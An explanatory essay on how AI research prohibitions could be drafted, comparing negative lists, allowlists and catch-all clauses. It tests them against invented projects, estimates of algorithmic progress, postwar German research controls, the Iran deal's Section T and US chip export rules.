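# Negative lists, allowlists and catch-all clauses in AI research prohibitions

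## What a research ban must define, and what relabeling is

A research ban is a rule, in a statute or a treaty, that forbids people to investigate certain questions or develop certain methods. States already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons, and some recent proposals would do the same for parts of artificial intelligence (AI). Drafters must state which research a ban covers, and they can do so in three basic ways. A negative list bans the research areas it names and leaves everything else lawful. An allowlist permits only the areas, methods or institutions it names and bans everything else in the field. A catch-all clause is general wording that extends a ban to unnamed research with a stated purpose, use or effect. The choice affects how easily a laboratory can escape the ban by describing its work differently, and who bears the risk when nobody can tell whether a project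 is legal.

### Why some proposals restrict research as well as chips

Plans for slowing AI development often start with computing power, or "compute", because the chips are expensive, specialized and hard to hide in large numbers. A government can cap the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer may use to train a model, then monitor the data centers where such training would have to happen. But better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability every year, a trend called algorithmic progress. A cap that keeps dangerous models out of reach today may therefore fail in a few years even if everyone complies.

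*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) pairs a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP with restrictions on research. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international halt to progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The paper calls restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but gives three reasons to do it. First, steady algorithmic progress would shrink the clusters that inspectors have to find, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. Second, progress also comes in jumps. The paper cites an estimate from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) that the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold on its own. Third, a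 method outside deep learning, the current practice of training large neural networks on data, might need so little compute that no cap would restrict it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, concludes that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Research needs compute too, so a limit on chips could slow it along with training, but even a tight limit may leave much of it possible. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, that were used in two openly released models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the original paper on each innovation to estimate the compute behind its experiments. A limit of eight H100s (Nvidia data-center chips) would still have allowed about half of the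 innovations. Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations in total, though testing such ideas can take many chips at once.

Eight H100s cost roughly a quarter of a million dollars at 2025 prices, which is more than a hobbyist spends but not much for a company or university. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable", meaning that he knows of no mechanism that could reliably find all of them. He adds that he did not investigate this in depth.

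Barnett's count has gaps. Published papers leave out failed experiments and later trials at larger scale, so finding these ideas took more compute than his figures show, though researchers with limited compute would waste less of it. He had no access to the innovations of closed laboratories and did not look at post-training, the later stage that now produces "reasoning" models. The compute behind a typical innovation is also growing. If the trend holds to 2028, the median innovation will come from hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which inspectors have a much better chance of finding. Scher notes that many ideas succeed in small trials and fail in large ones, so anyone who wants to advance the frontier must eventually run something more visible. The evidence still supports the fairly modest claim that chip limits alone let a good deal of early-stage research through.

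*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which comes from outside MIRI, reaches a similar conclusion on thinner evidence, the single case of DeepSeek-V3. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained that model in about 2.8 million chip-hours while US export controls limited its supply of chips. Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million hours on better chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. The company's chief executive has also complained that chip bans, rather than money, are its problem, which suggests that hardware controls hurt even where they fail to stop progress.

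### How fast compute needs are falling

How much a research ban adds to a compute cap depends on how much training efficiency improves each year, and published estimates vary widely. The standard estimate is 3× a year, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that covers models from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls to a third every twelve months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6×, also based on work from 2024.

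*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 6× using a different method. It places many benchmarks on one scale, uses three families of Llama models to estimate how much extra compute improves capability, and attributes the remaining improvement to better methods. The three families gave about 5×, 4× and 20×, and the full uncertainty range is 1× (no progress) to 50×.

Catch-up progress, a separate quantity, measures how quickly others can match a capability with less compute once somebody has reached it. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16× to 60× a year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the results are averaged. It fits a line through the lowest-compute training runs at each capability level. Some of those lines rest on two or three models, and one level gave a rate of nearly 30,000×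 a year. The author expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. In the comments, a critic objected that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, which inflates the result, but agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up.

Ho returned to the question in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. He found published estimates from about 1.1× to 300× and offered 10× as his best guess, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Gundlach's estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is near the bottom of the range, at about 1.6× a year when data and model size stay fixed.

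Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 chips or more. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. If training runs last as long as they do now, a 625-fold gain in efficiency would let an unmonitored 16-chip cluster do the work of a 10,000-chip run.

| Yearly gain | What the figure covers | Source | Years to a 625-fold gain |
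|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Fixed data and model size | Gundlach | 13.7 |
| 3× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | Ho and colleagues | 5.9 |
| 6× | Frontier models, central estimate | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3.6 |
| 10× | All training, best guess | Epoch AI | 2.8 |
| 16× to 60× | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | MIRI Technical Governance Team | 2.3 to 1.6 |

Without a research ban, a compute cap remains effective for more than a decade at the top of the table, but at the bottom it stops working before most treaties would have entered into force.

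The shorter times probably overstate the danger under an actual cap. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 may come from two changes whose benefit grows with scale: the move to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, and a better balance between model size and training data. If that is right, a cap on compute would also slow progress of this kind. Catch-up rates have a similar weakness because they depend partly on distillation, in which developers train small models on the output of large ones. A ban on new large models would leave only the existing ones to learn from.

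Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, looks at the opposite worry, that AI systems doing AI research could speed up their own progress. His model holds computing power and human staff fixed, which is close to the situation a hard cap would create. Progress accelerated without limit in 49% of his simulated draws. The share was zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, so the percentages deserve little weight, but they show that the outcome depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress, which nobody has measured well.

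Ho suggests that most of the gain credited to "algorithmic progress" comes from better training data, and that the term is "probably a bit of a misnomer". If so, a ban on research into algorithms would miss most of what it was meant to stop.

### The three designs and their default rules

The easiest way to tell the designs apart is to take a project that no entry names and ask whether it is legal. The answer is the default rule. A negative list might read:

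> No person shall conduct research into methods that reduce the computation needed to train a general-purpose AI model, or into methods of training such a model across separate sites.

Under a negative list, research is permitted by default. A researcher may go ahead with any project that is not on the list, however much it worries the regulator.

An allowlist reverses the default:

> No person shall conduct research in artificial intelligence, except research on medical imaging, weather forecasting, or the safety testing of models already in service.

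Under an allowlist, a project that isn't on the list is illegal, but only if it counts as AI research. Somebody still has to define "artificial intelligence", and a team that can plausibly call its work statistics or operations research falls outside the rule. An allowlist therefore still needs a definition that people can argue about, though it has to define where the field ends rather than distinguish between kinds of research within it.

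A specimen catch-all clause:

> No person shall conduct research that the person knows or has reason to know is likely to make general-purpose AI models more capable, whether or not another provision names that research.

Whether the specimen clause covers the unnamed project depends on facts about the project and the person running it, and somebody has to judge those facts. The clause contains an effects test, which depends on what the research does or is likely to do, whatever its purpose. A purpose test would depend on what the research is for, and the clause would then read "that the person intends to". The words "knows or has reason to know" set the knowledge standard, so the clause binds only people who know of the effect or have reason to know of it. Without those words, the clause would also bind a researcher who could not have foreseen the effect.

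Catch-all clauses rarely appear without a list, because they exist to cover what lists miss. For example, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty article on restricted research combines a general test with named areas.

### Missing too much and catching too much

A ban is under-inclusive if it misses research it was meant to stop, and over-inclusive if it catches research it was meant to allow. These errors do not simply trade off against each other, because the same wording can produce both. For example, a ban on "new training algorithms" misses a company that gains efficiency by cleaning its data, but catches a biologist who writes a new training algorithm for a small model of protein shapes.

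A ban that is too narrow does a different kind of harm from one that is too broad. Ideas that a narrow ban misses can spread, and Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse. A legislature can repeal an over-broad ban, although the delay will already have harmed patients and students. Broader wording also affects many more people. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, and the number of people with basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions. A clause that binds the last group in order to reach the first will mostly restrict people who were never going to build anything dangerous. Better drafting will not settle whether that is justified, because the answer depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

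### What relabeling is

Relabeling is giving research a new description that puts it outside a ban, without changing what the research achieves. The baseline is the description that other researchers in the field would ordinarily give. The new description can be true. For example, a training method that uses fewer operations also saves electricity and money and lets poorer universities take part, so its inventors can honestly describe it in several ways, and only one of them may match the wording of the ban. Relabeling also doesn't require bad faith. A scientist might adopt the energy-saving description because a funder likes it. The ban has still failed, although a court may consider her motive when setting a penalty.

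Concealment, unlike relabeling, means lying about what was done, as when a company reports a test of cooling equipment but trains a language model instead. Good inspection defeats concealment because the code and logs contradict the report. With relabeling, an inspector can read every line of code, find the report accurate, and still have no grounds to act. Scher's 28 ways to verify research restrictions, which include whistleblower rewards, search warrants and automated code review, mainly address concealment. Code review also helps a little with relabeling, since it examines the program rather than the grant application. But the reviewer needs a definition to apply, and Scher deliberately leaves open which research the ban would cover.

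Real redirection means doing different work. A language-model team that stops improving general models and switches to finding tumors in scans has done what the ban was meant to achieve. On paper this looks the same as relabeling, because both produce a new project title and a new budget line. The results differ, but they may take a year or more to appear.

The remaining case is unforeseen novelty, or work nobody thought to name. A negative list written in 2016 could not have named the transformer. The transformer's inventors would not have needed to redescribe their work to avoid the ban, because the list predated it.

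A laboratory may pick a method because the list of banned methods omits it, then use it to achieve the same result as a banned one. This is a borderline case. It is not strictly relabeling, because the work itself has changed as well as its description, but a regulator would have good reason to object.

### Five invented projects

Applying each design to the same five invented cases allows a fair comparison. A well-aimed ban serves the purpose of the proposals described earlier, which is to keep general-purpose AI from becoming more capable or cheaper to train while letting other research continue. Someone who rejects that purpose would ban none of the five projects.

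Project A cuts the compute for training a language model by a third and presents the work as energy saving. This is a clear case of relabeling, and a well-aimed ban should stop it. Training the same model now takes two thirds of the operations, a gain of 1.5×, or a little over four months of progress at 3× a year. People would mainly disagree about whether a gain of this size is worth regulating. Four months matters if many groups each find a similar gain, but a regulator who pursues every such saving will end up policing routine engineering. People who care about the electricity could add that the saving is real and that a rule against it would be odd to defend in public. A sensible ban might cover energy savings that come from using fewer operations but allow better cooling or cheaper power, which don't affect what anyone can train with a given number of operations.

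In project B, a company builds a general problem solver without neural networks, say by combining logical rules with automated search. A well-aimed ban should also stop this project if the company is really pursuing general ability and making progress. Scher and colleagues have this case in mind when they warn about other paradigms, and the project would probably stay under a compute cap. But it is hard to tell whether a project meets those two conditions, because ordinary software for scheduling flights or checking proofs uses the same ingredients. A skeptic can fairly say that nobody should go to prison over a program that will most likely never work, and a supporter of the ban can answer that it would be too late to prohibit the program once it works.

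Project C is a hospital team that trains a network to read scans and, in doing so, finds a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers during training. The optimizer also speeds up the training of general models. This is plausible because AdamW, a widely used optimizer in Barnett's 2025 catalog, came from experiments that a single H100 could repeat in less than a day. The ban should allow the scan reader but keep the optimizer away from general models, and that is hard to draft. A carve-out for medical research, meaning an express exception for named work within a wider ban, would protect the team but also allow the optimizer to be used in general models. Without a carve-out, the team has broken the law by accident. Reasonable people would also disagree about publication, because doctors expect to see the full method behind a diagnostic tool, and that method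 includes the optimizer the ban needs to restrict.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained networks. In project D, one of their studies explains why a certain kind of training run fails, and other people use the explanation to train stronger models. A well-aimed ban should allow the study but stop people from using it this way. This is probably the most contested of the five cases. Scher and colleagues suggest that a strong record of research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) could be a condition for lifting restrictions. Interpretability contributes to that research, so a ban that stopped project D would delay the lifting of restrictions. But once the explanation is public, only the rule against using it remains as a safeguard, and users may need only a computing cluster too small to find. Some people would accept that risk, while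 others would want someone to review such studies before publication, which would burden researchers who have done nothing wrong.

Project E is a group of students who re-run a published 2024 method on one graphics card. The ban should leave them alone because they add nothing to what anyone can already read. The small scale of their equipment is a poor reason to exempt them, since one modern card is enough to discover something. By Barnett's figures, a single H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second, compared with 85 trillion for the machine behind the original transformer experiments. A strict regulator might object that people learn to invent new methods by copying old ones, and that some of these students will be doing frontier research in five years. That is true of most computer science teaching, so a ban that took the objection seriously would have to restrict teaching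 as well.

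## Banning listed research areas

Most criminal law already takes the form of a negative list. The argument for writing an AI research ban in the same way has four premises:

1. People can obey a ban only if they can tell what it covers.
2. They can tell what it covers if it names the research area.
3. The dangerous research lies in a few areas that drafters already know.
4. Officials can revise the list faster than researchers can move to unlisted work.

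If all four claims are true, a list stops the dangerous work with little burden on anyone else. But some of the claims are stronger than others. The claim that people need to know what a ban covers is hard to deny, at least when the penalty is prison. The claims about known areas and fast revision are predictions about how a field will develop, and similar predictions elsewhere have a mixed record.

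Unclear rules also stop lawful work, even though people live with vague duties all the time, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, a commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the agency that runs export controls, that smaller firms would either break the rules unknowingly or "over-comply" by halting legitimate trade. The agency denied that the rules were so obscure, but simplified them anyway. In one place it replaced a general phrase about any other item that met the performance limits with a list of nine product categories.

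### Why courts read criminal lists narrowly

A lawyer defending a researcher under a negative list could start with the maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, which means that naming one thing excludes others. If a statute bans five kinds of research, a judge will usually infer that the legislature did not mean to ban a sixth. In US criminal law, the rule of lenity also gives the defendant the benefit of any serious ambiguity that remains after a court has tried the usual methods of interpretation. The rationale is that legislatures should decide what is criminal and that people deserve warning before the state punishes them.

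In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for having a stolen airplane flown across state lines. The statute covered stolen motor vehicles, which it defined to include "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Although an airplane fits those words literally, Justice Holmes held that most people would take them to mean vehicles that run on land, so the statute had not given fair warning. Congress did not add aircraft until 1945. Germany closed a similar gap faster. Its highest criminal court ruled in 1899 that tapping an electricity supply was not theft, because electricity was not a "thing", and parliament created a separate offense the following year.

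A list of banned AI research would invite the same arguments. For example, engineers can sometimes combine two finished models into a better one by averaging their internal numbers. If the list bans new "training methods", a defendant could argue that averaging is not training.

These principles have limits. US courts often find that a statute is clear enough and never reach lenity, and a legislature can weaken the *expressio unius* argument by stating that its list only gives examples. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states read a treaty by its ordinary meaning in light of its object and purpose. An arbitrator could therefore read a treaty's list more broadly than a judge could read the criminal statute that implements it, and the judge might acquit a researcher whose work puts her country in breach of the treaty.

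### A five-entry list for AI

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has an undated draft treaty. Article VIII of the draft designates five kinds of work as "Restricted Research".

| Entry | What it names | Invented projects it would probably restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods for creating frontier models | A topic and an effect | A, possibly C, and the later use of D |
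| Distributed training, or training suited to consumer hardware | A topic | E, depending on the method |
| AI paradigms beyond machine learning | A topic | B |
| Advances in making AI chips | A topic | None |
| Design of faster or more efficient AI chips | A topic and an effect | None |

The entry on frontier models covers only improvements that "would improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". This is an effects test inside a negative list, and it deals well with relabeling. Calling the method in project A energy saving doesn't exempt it, because the entry depends on what the method does. But the entry doesn't define "efficiency" or set a minimum gain, so better cooling might count too.

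The entry also has no knowledge standard, which matters for the hospital team in project C. The team's new optimizer would improve frontier models whether or not anyone at the hospital realizes it. The team's lawyer could answer that they improved the methods for reading scans, and that the entry applies only once somebody uses the optimizer on a frontier model. A court that applied lenity strictly might agree. Publishing the optimizer would then be lawful until someone used it that way, so it could spread freely. In project D, an explanation of why a training run fails is not itself an improved method. The interpretability study is therefore probably lawful, while using it to train stronger models is restricted, which is roughly the result a well-aimed ban should produce.

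The list includes distributed training because inspectors can find a large data center more easily than the same number of chips scattered across many sites. But engineers call any training across many chips "distributed", so the entry, read literally, also covers all frontier training inside a single building. Even if the word means only training across separate sites, the entry would cover federated learning, which hospitals use to train a shared model without pooling patients' records.

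The same entry could cover the students in project E, who add nothing new. If they re-run GaLore, a 2024 technique for training a seven-billion-parameter model within the memory of one consumer graphics card, they are working on a restricted topic. The frontier-model entry would not cover them because it requires an improvement. In this case, restricting a topic is worse than restricting an effect because it also covers people who repeat old work.

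Project B, the general problem solver without neural networks, falls under "paradigms beyond machine learning". This entry covers theorem provers and old-fashioned expert systems whether or not they could ever become dangerous, yet the company in project B may be able to avoid it fairly easily by adding a small neural network to guide the search, calling the whole system machine learning, and pointing out that nobody creates frontier models this way. Whether that works depends on how the treaty defines a frontier model. Such a hybrid is plausible, since AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, combined neural networks with search. A footnote on the same page cites AlphaGo as a system that does not fit neatly into today's stages of model development.

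Researchers can't tell from the list alone whether a listed project is illegal. The treaty would create an international agency, the ISIA, whose Research Controls division would classify restricted work as Controlled or Banned. Controlled work may continue under monitoring, so the clarity of the list depends on how the division distinguishes the two categories and whether it publishes its classifications. The division would also answer researchers' questions and could revise the definitions as conditions change.

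The draft also forbids states to share banned research by "teaching" or "publishing" it. In the United States, such a rule would raise a constitutional question that the Supreme Court has never settled. According to the footnotes to the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, the government tried in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case as moot before the Court could rule.

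### German research after 1945

The Allies imposed a list of banned research on occupied Germany, and the British wanted it to be short. According to Stamm-Kuhlmann's *Deutsche Forschung und internationale Integration 1945-1955*, British experts thought it impossible to supervise all German research and warned that trying "would tend to defeat its own object". A cabinet paper that Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin signed in November 1945 proposed controlling only specified dangerous fields and giving the rest "free play". This is also a practical argument for a negative list, since a government has few inspectors and should use them on dangerous research.

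The four occupying powers adopted the Allied Control Council's Law No. 25, *Control of Scientific Research*, on April 29, 1946. Schedule A banned applied research in nine areas, including nuclear physics, rocket and jet propulsion, shipbuilding and electronic coding. Schedule B listed nine more, including everyday industrial subjects such as ball bearings and synthetic rubber, in which applied research needed written permission from the commander of the occupation zone. The law gave the commander no similar power to permit research under Schedule A. Two further schedules dealt with chemicals. Under Schedule D, for example, research on making chlorine was illegal, while research on using it needed permission. Penalties went as high as death in serious cases.

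Law No. 25 was stricter than a pure negative list. It also banned research of "a wholly or primarily military nature", a catch-all clause, and allowed the remaining research only at authorized establishments. The Council required these establishments to report every four months and to give written notice before starting applied research on an unlisted subject. Officials could therefore see new work before it produced results.

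The two schedules also made relabeling less useful. Schedule A covered radar without naming it, by banning research on electromagnetic radiation "which has as its purpose" the detection of objects, the location or remote control of vehicles, or the destruction of living matter, with an exception for medicine. Schedule B covered every other use of such radiation. A physicist who redescribed a radar project as something else would only have moved it from the banned list to the list requiring permission, and the zone commander would have seen the application.

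Fundamental research was mostly legal, even on Schedule A subjects. The law banned it only if it was military research or needed installations whose size or special construction would make them valuable for applied military work. This resembles a compute cap, which also treats large equipment as a sign of danger when the subject matter is hard to judge. Both would miss dangerous research that needs little equipment.

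In November 1946, less than seven months after adopting the law, the Council lowered the concentration at which hydrogen peroxide counted as a banned rocket fuel from 50% to 37%. In September 1949 the three western powers replaced the law in their zones. The American version, *Überwachung der wissenschaftlichen Forschung* (1949), which the Bavarian law gazette printed, set the hydrogen peroxide limit at 40%, added the mass production of disease-spreading microbes to Schedule A, and moved shipbuilding from the banned list to the permission list. It also exempted nine kinds of ordinary engineering from Schedule A, including steam turbines, heat exchangers and ventilation systems. Terms like "aerodynamics" and "hydrodynamics" were easy to recognize, but the drafters presumably found that they had also covered a good deal of harmless work.

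German research establishments in the American zone filed applications and reports, and a CIA notice, *Research Establishments*, offers a complete set from 1946 to 1948 on loan. These filings are weak evidence of compliance, because a laboratory that relabeled its work would also have filed reports.

The best-documented breach of Law No. 25 was by the Soviet Union, one of the powers that wrote it. When the Council adopted the law, the Soviet Union had German engineers developing jet aircraft and rockets in its zone, which Schedule A prohibited. Sobolev and Khazanov's *German Specialists in the USSR* quotes a report to Stalin in which Ivan Serov, a senior Soviet security officer, warned that the law "can cause us additional difficulties". RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* adds that Soviet officials feared the other allies would accuse them of violations and demand inspections.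 In October 1946 Soviet troops moved the engineers and their families to the USSR. The list seems to have been clear enough to worry a state that was breaking it, but the law was at most one of several causes of the move. Moscow also wanted more secrecy, and it had ordered the transfer twelve days before the Council adopted the law.

The ban also did not erase what scientists knew about building weapons. One British official had warned that military scientists would use peaceful projects to "keep their hands in" until the occupiers left. According to Stamm-Kuhlmann, former weapons researchers returned to many of their old projects when the controls ended in 1955.

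### Nuclear weapons research in the Iran deal

Section T of Annex I to the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other powers had a much shorter list. In it, Iran agreed not to engage in four activities that could contribute to designing a nuclear explosive device:

- developing or using computer models to simulate such a device
- work on multi-point detonation systems suitable for one
- work on explosive diagnostic equipment suitable for developing one, such as very fast cameras
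- work on explosively driven neutron sources, which can start the chain reaction

The Joint Commission, which was made up of the deal's participants, could approve detonation systems and diagnostic equipment for non-nuclear purposes, subject to monitoring. Section T had no such exception for computer models or neutron sources.

Nuclear weapons research is a favorable case for a negative list. Physicists have known for decades roughly what a bomb designer must do, so assuming that the danger lies in a few known areas is much safer here than in AI. The entries are also narrow, but two of them use the word "suitable", so an inspector would have to judge what the equipment can do.

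Diplomats and analysts disagreed about whether anyone could check compliance with Section T. Blanc argued in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (2017) that the deal's opponents were mainly claiming that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lacked the authority or ability to verify Section T, which is different from claiming that Iran had broken it. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) reported that Iran was complying with the deal, but this finding was about the agreement as a whole. The Institute for Science and International Security later alleged in *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* that Iran had done prohibited computer modeling after 2016, and added that such work is "easily disguised with cover stories". It called the violations "likely", so the record on Section T remains uncertain. Iran declared the whole deal terminated in October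 2025.

The entry on computer models is the most relevant to AI because nearly all AI research is software. A neutron source or a detonation test involves physical equipment, but a simulation of an explosion is software, and much of that software also has uses in conventional weapons or mining. If inspectors struggled with that entry, they would probably find most of an AI list at least as hard.

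### The chips Nvidia built below a threshold

The US chip controls were a clear test of the premise about fast revision. The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score was the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. It exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second and performed 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992.

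A chip had to cross both thresholds to be covered, so lowering one figure was enough to exempt it from the rule. In November 2022, a month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800 for the Chinese market. It kept the A100's performance but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in March 2023, also at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. The H800's performance score was about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

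In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the old criteria, dropping the transfer rate and requiring a license for any data-center chip scoring 4,800 or more. The new rule also covered chips scoring at least 1,600 with a performance density (score per square millimeter) of 5.92 or more, to keep buyers from combining many smaller chips instead. The A800 and H800 both needed a license under the new rule.

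The new rule took effect on November 17, 2023, about thirteen months after the first one. When companies asked for more time to prepare, the agency answered that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. But the flaw in the 2022 criteria had left a gap about twice that long. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits, and the government eventually restricted it by sending the company a notice.

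The slower connection made the A800 and H800 somewhat worse for large training runs, so Nvidia did more than rename the chips, as in the borderline case described earlier.

An important difference between chips and research is that chips have measurable parameters. An official could read the H800's specifications, see which criterion had failed and write a better one. A research project has no specification sheet. The nearest equivalent would be the amount of compute a new method saves, but somebody has to run the method to find that out, and a ban applies before the experiment starts. The saving can also depend on the size of the model. A rule against methods that save more than, say, 20% would therefore be hard to apply to a proposal.

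Chip exports are also easier to stop after a mistake than the spread of research. Once the 2023 rule took effect, Nvidia needed a license to ship any more H800s to China, but no government can withdraw a method that has been published. Mistakes in a research list may also be harder to notice. Nvidia announced its new products because it wanted to sell them, while a laboratory can keep an unlisted method to itself, so officials may not learn that the list needs revising. A government would therefore probably take longer to correct a list of banned research than the United States took to correct its chip rules.

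### How much a yearly revision could concede

Suppose officials revise a negative list once a year to cover everything that has appeared since the last revision. Suppose also that every researcher switches to unlisted work immediately after a revision and makes progress as fast as before. Training efficiency would then improve by a full year's gain between revisions, despite the ban. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year and officials revise the list every *T* years, the gain in each cycle is a factor of *g* to the power *T*.

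| Yearly gain | Yearly revision, all progress moves | Yearly revision, half of progress moves | Quarterly revision, all progress moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 1.6× | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| 3× | 3× | 1.7× | 1.3× |
| 10× | 10× | 3.2× | 1.8× |

(Half means half on a logarithmic scale, so two such gains multiply to the full yearly gain.)

The figures that assume all progress moves to unlisted areas are an upper bound on what a list loses in each cycle. Researchers take time to learn a new area, unlisted areas may have fewer good ideas left to find, and some people would stop working on training efficiency altogether once a government had made its wishes clear. Nobody knows what share of progress could move, so the column that assumes half is only an illustration.

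The bound depends on officials catching every method at each revision. If they miss one, it stays legal for another year, and an international body that needs the consent of many governments could take much longer to list it. The losses also accumulate, because banning a method in January doesn't undo what people learned from it the year before. At 3× a year, if all progress moves to unlisted methods, the 625-fold gain that would defeat a compute cap arrives in just under six years, the same as with no research ban. If half of it moves, the gain takes almost twelve.

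Officials could revise the list more often, and the Research Controls division in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft could propose changes without waiting for a fixed date. A rule like the one in Law No. 25, which required laboratories to describe unlisted work before starting it, would give officials earlier warning. But each revision can make a lawful project criminal partway through, and researchers can't plan a three-year project around a list they have to check every few months. Revising the list more often therefore gives up some of the predictability that made it attractive.

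## Permitting only listed research areas

An allowlist doesn't need updating to ban new methods, because any method not on it is already illegal. An allowlist adopted in 2016 would have outlawed work on the transformer a year before the transformer existed, along with thousands of harmless projects. Supporters accept this because they think that drafters can list safe research in advance but not dangerous research, and that missing one dangerous result would do more harm than delaying many safe ones. They also rely on the less obvious assumption that research in the permitted fields won't produce methods that strengthen general-purpose AI.

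### Whether safe research is easier to list than dangerous research

Drafters mostly can't list dangerous research methods in advance, but they have a better chance of listing dangerous effects. In 2016 a drafter could have banned "cheaper training of general models" without knowing how it would be achieved, and the *If Anyone Builds It* draft has an entry of this kind. But somebody must then judge whether each project is likely to have the banned effect, and an allowlist appeals most to people who don't trust anyone to make that judgment.

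Anyone who proposes permitting only listed research areas has to explain how they can tell which research is safe. Scher writes that "predicting downstream effects of research is inherently difficult", and this includes projects that look harmless. The best reply is to list only what already has a track record. Thousands of engineers have used the standard training methods of 2024, so the effects of those methods are known at the scales people have tried. A research topic has no such record, because it includes work that nobody has done yet.

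Suppose a share *p* of unlisted projects is dangerous, each dangerous result causes a loss *L*, and delaying a harmless project causes a loss *d*. Banning all unlisted projects is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*d*. If one dangerous result is as bad as a million delays, the ban is worthwhile as long as more than about one unlisted project in a million is dangerous. If the ban stops only half of the dangerous projects, that threshold doubles. The calculation also assumes that delays do little harm, which is doubtful for the alignment research that could let governments lift the ban. People whose estimates of *p* differ by a factor of a thousand can reach different answers, and no drafting technique will resolve that disagreement.

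The claim about permitted fields is the weakest of the four. In project C, the hospital team does only what a medical-imaging entry allows and still finds an optimizer that speeds up the training of general models. In a similar real case, researchers at the University of Freiburg designed the network U-Net in 2015 to outline cells in microscope images, and a few years later it formed the core of image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Those generators aren't general-purpose AI, but a training method could spread from a narrow field to general models in the same way. Drafters could reduce the problem by allowing only known methods within each field, although they would then have to list methods as well as topics.

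### Topics, methods, models and institutions

| What the list names | Example of an entry | What an inspector checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Medical imaging | Whether the project is really about scans | Permitted work can produce general methods |
| Methods | A particular optimizer | Whether the training code contains anything else | It covers only the runs that somebody inspects |
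| Models | A particular finished model | Whether the chips are running that model | Nobody can prove what a model is unable to do |
| Institutions | A licensed laboratory | Who is doing the work, and where | A licensed laboratory can still do dangerous work |

Allied Law No. 25 included an allowlist of institutions, permitting research in occupied Germany only at authorized establishments. This kind of allowlist is probably the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can tell whether a laboratory has a license without understanding its research. But the government still needs another rule for what research licensed laboratories may do. In AI, the obvious candidates for a license would be today's leading companies, but Scher names OpenAI and Anthropic as high-risk organizations because they have the expertise and resources to break a ban. He suggests placing full-time auditors in such organizations,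 much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

### Approved training methods

The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 includes an allowlist of methods, the "AI Technique Whitelist". An international technical body would write and maintain it. The list would apply only to training runs of more than 10²² FLOP, or about a week of computation on sixteen H100s. Smaller runs would need no approval, and runs above the agreement's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would generally stay illegal.

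Before starting a run between those limits, a developer would submit all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors representing the United States and China would check at the facility that the code used only listed techniques, and both would have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could also approve a set of small changes in advance, so that engineers could make routine adjustments partway through.

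Because the agreement also restricts research into better training methods, the inspectors could treat any new method in the code as evidence that somebody had done restricted research. They wouldn't have to work out whether an unfamiliar optimizer was dangerous. Scher explains that a violator might risk showing them a new method because a secret laboratory may have enough chips to discover it but too few to train a large model with it, and so would want to use a monitored cluster for the final run. Software could do much of the checking, which would help companies keep their code private. Scher considers this review one of the most useful of his 28 mechanisms.

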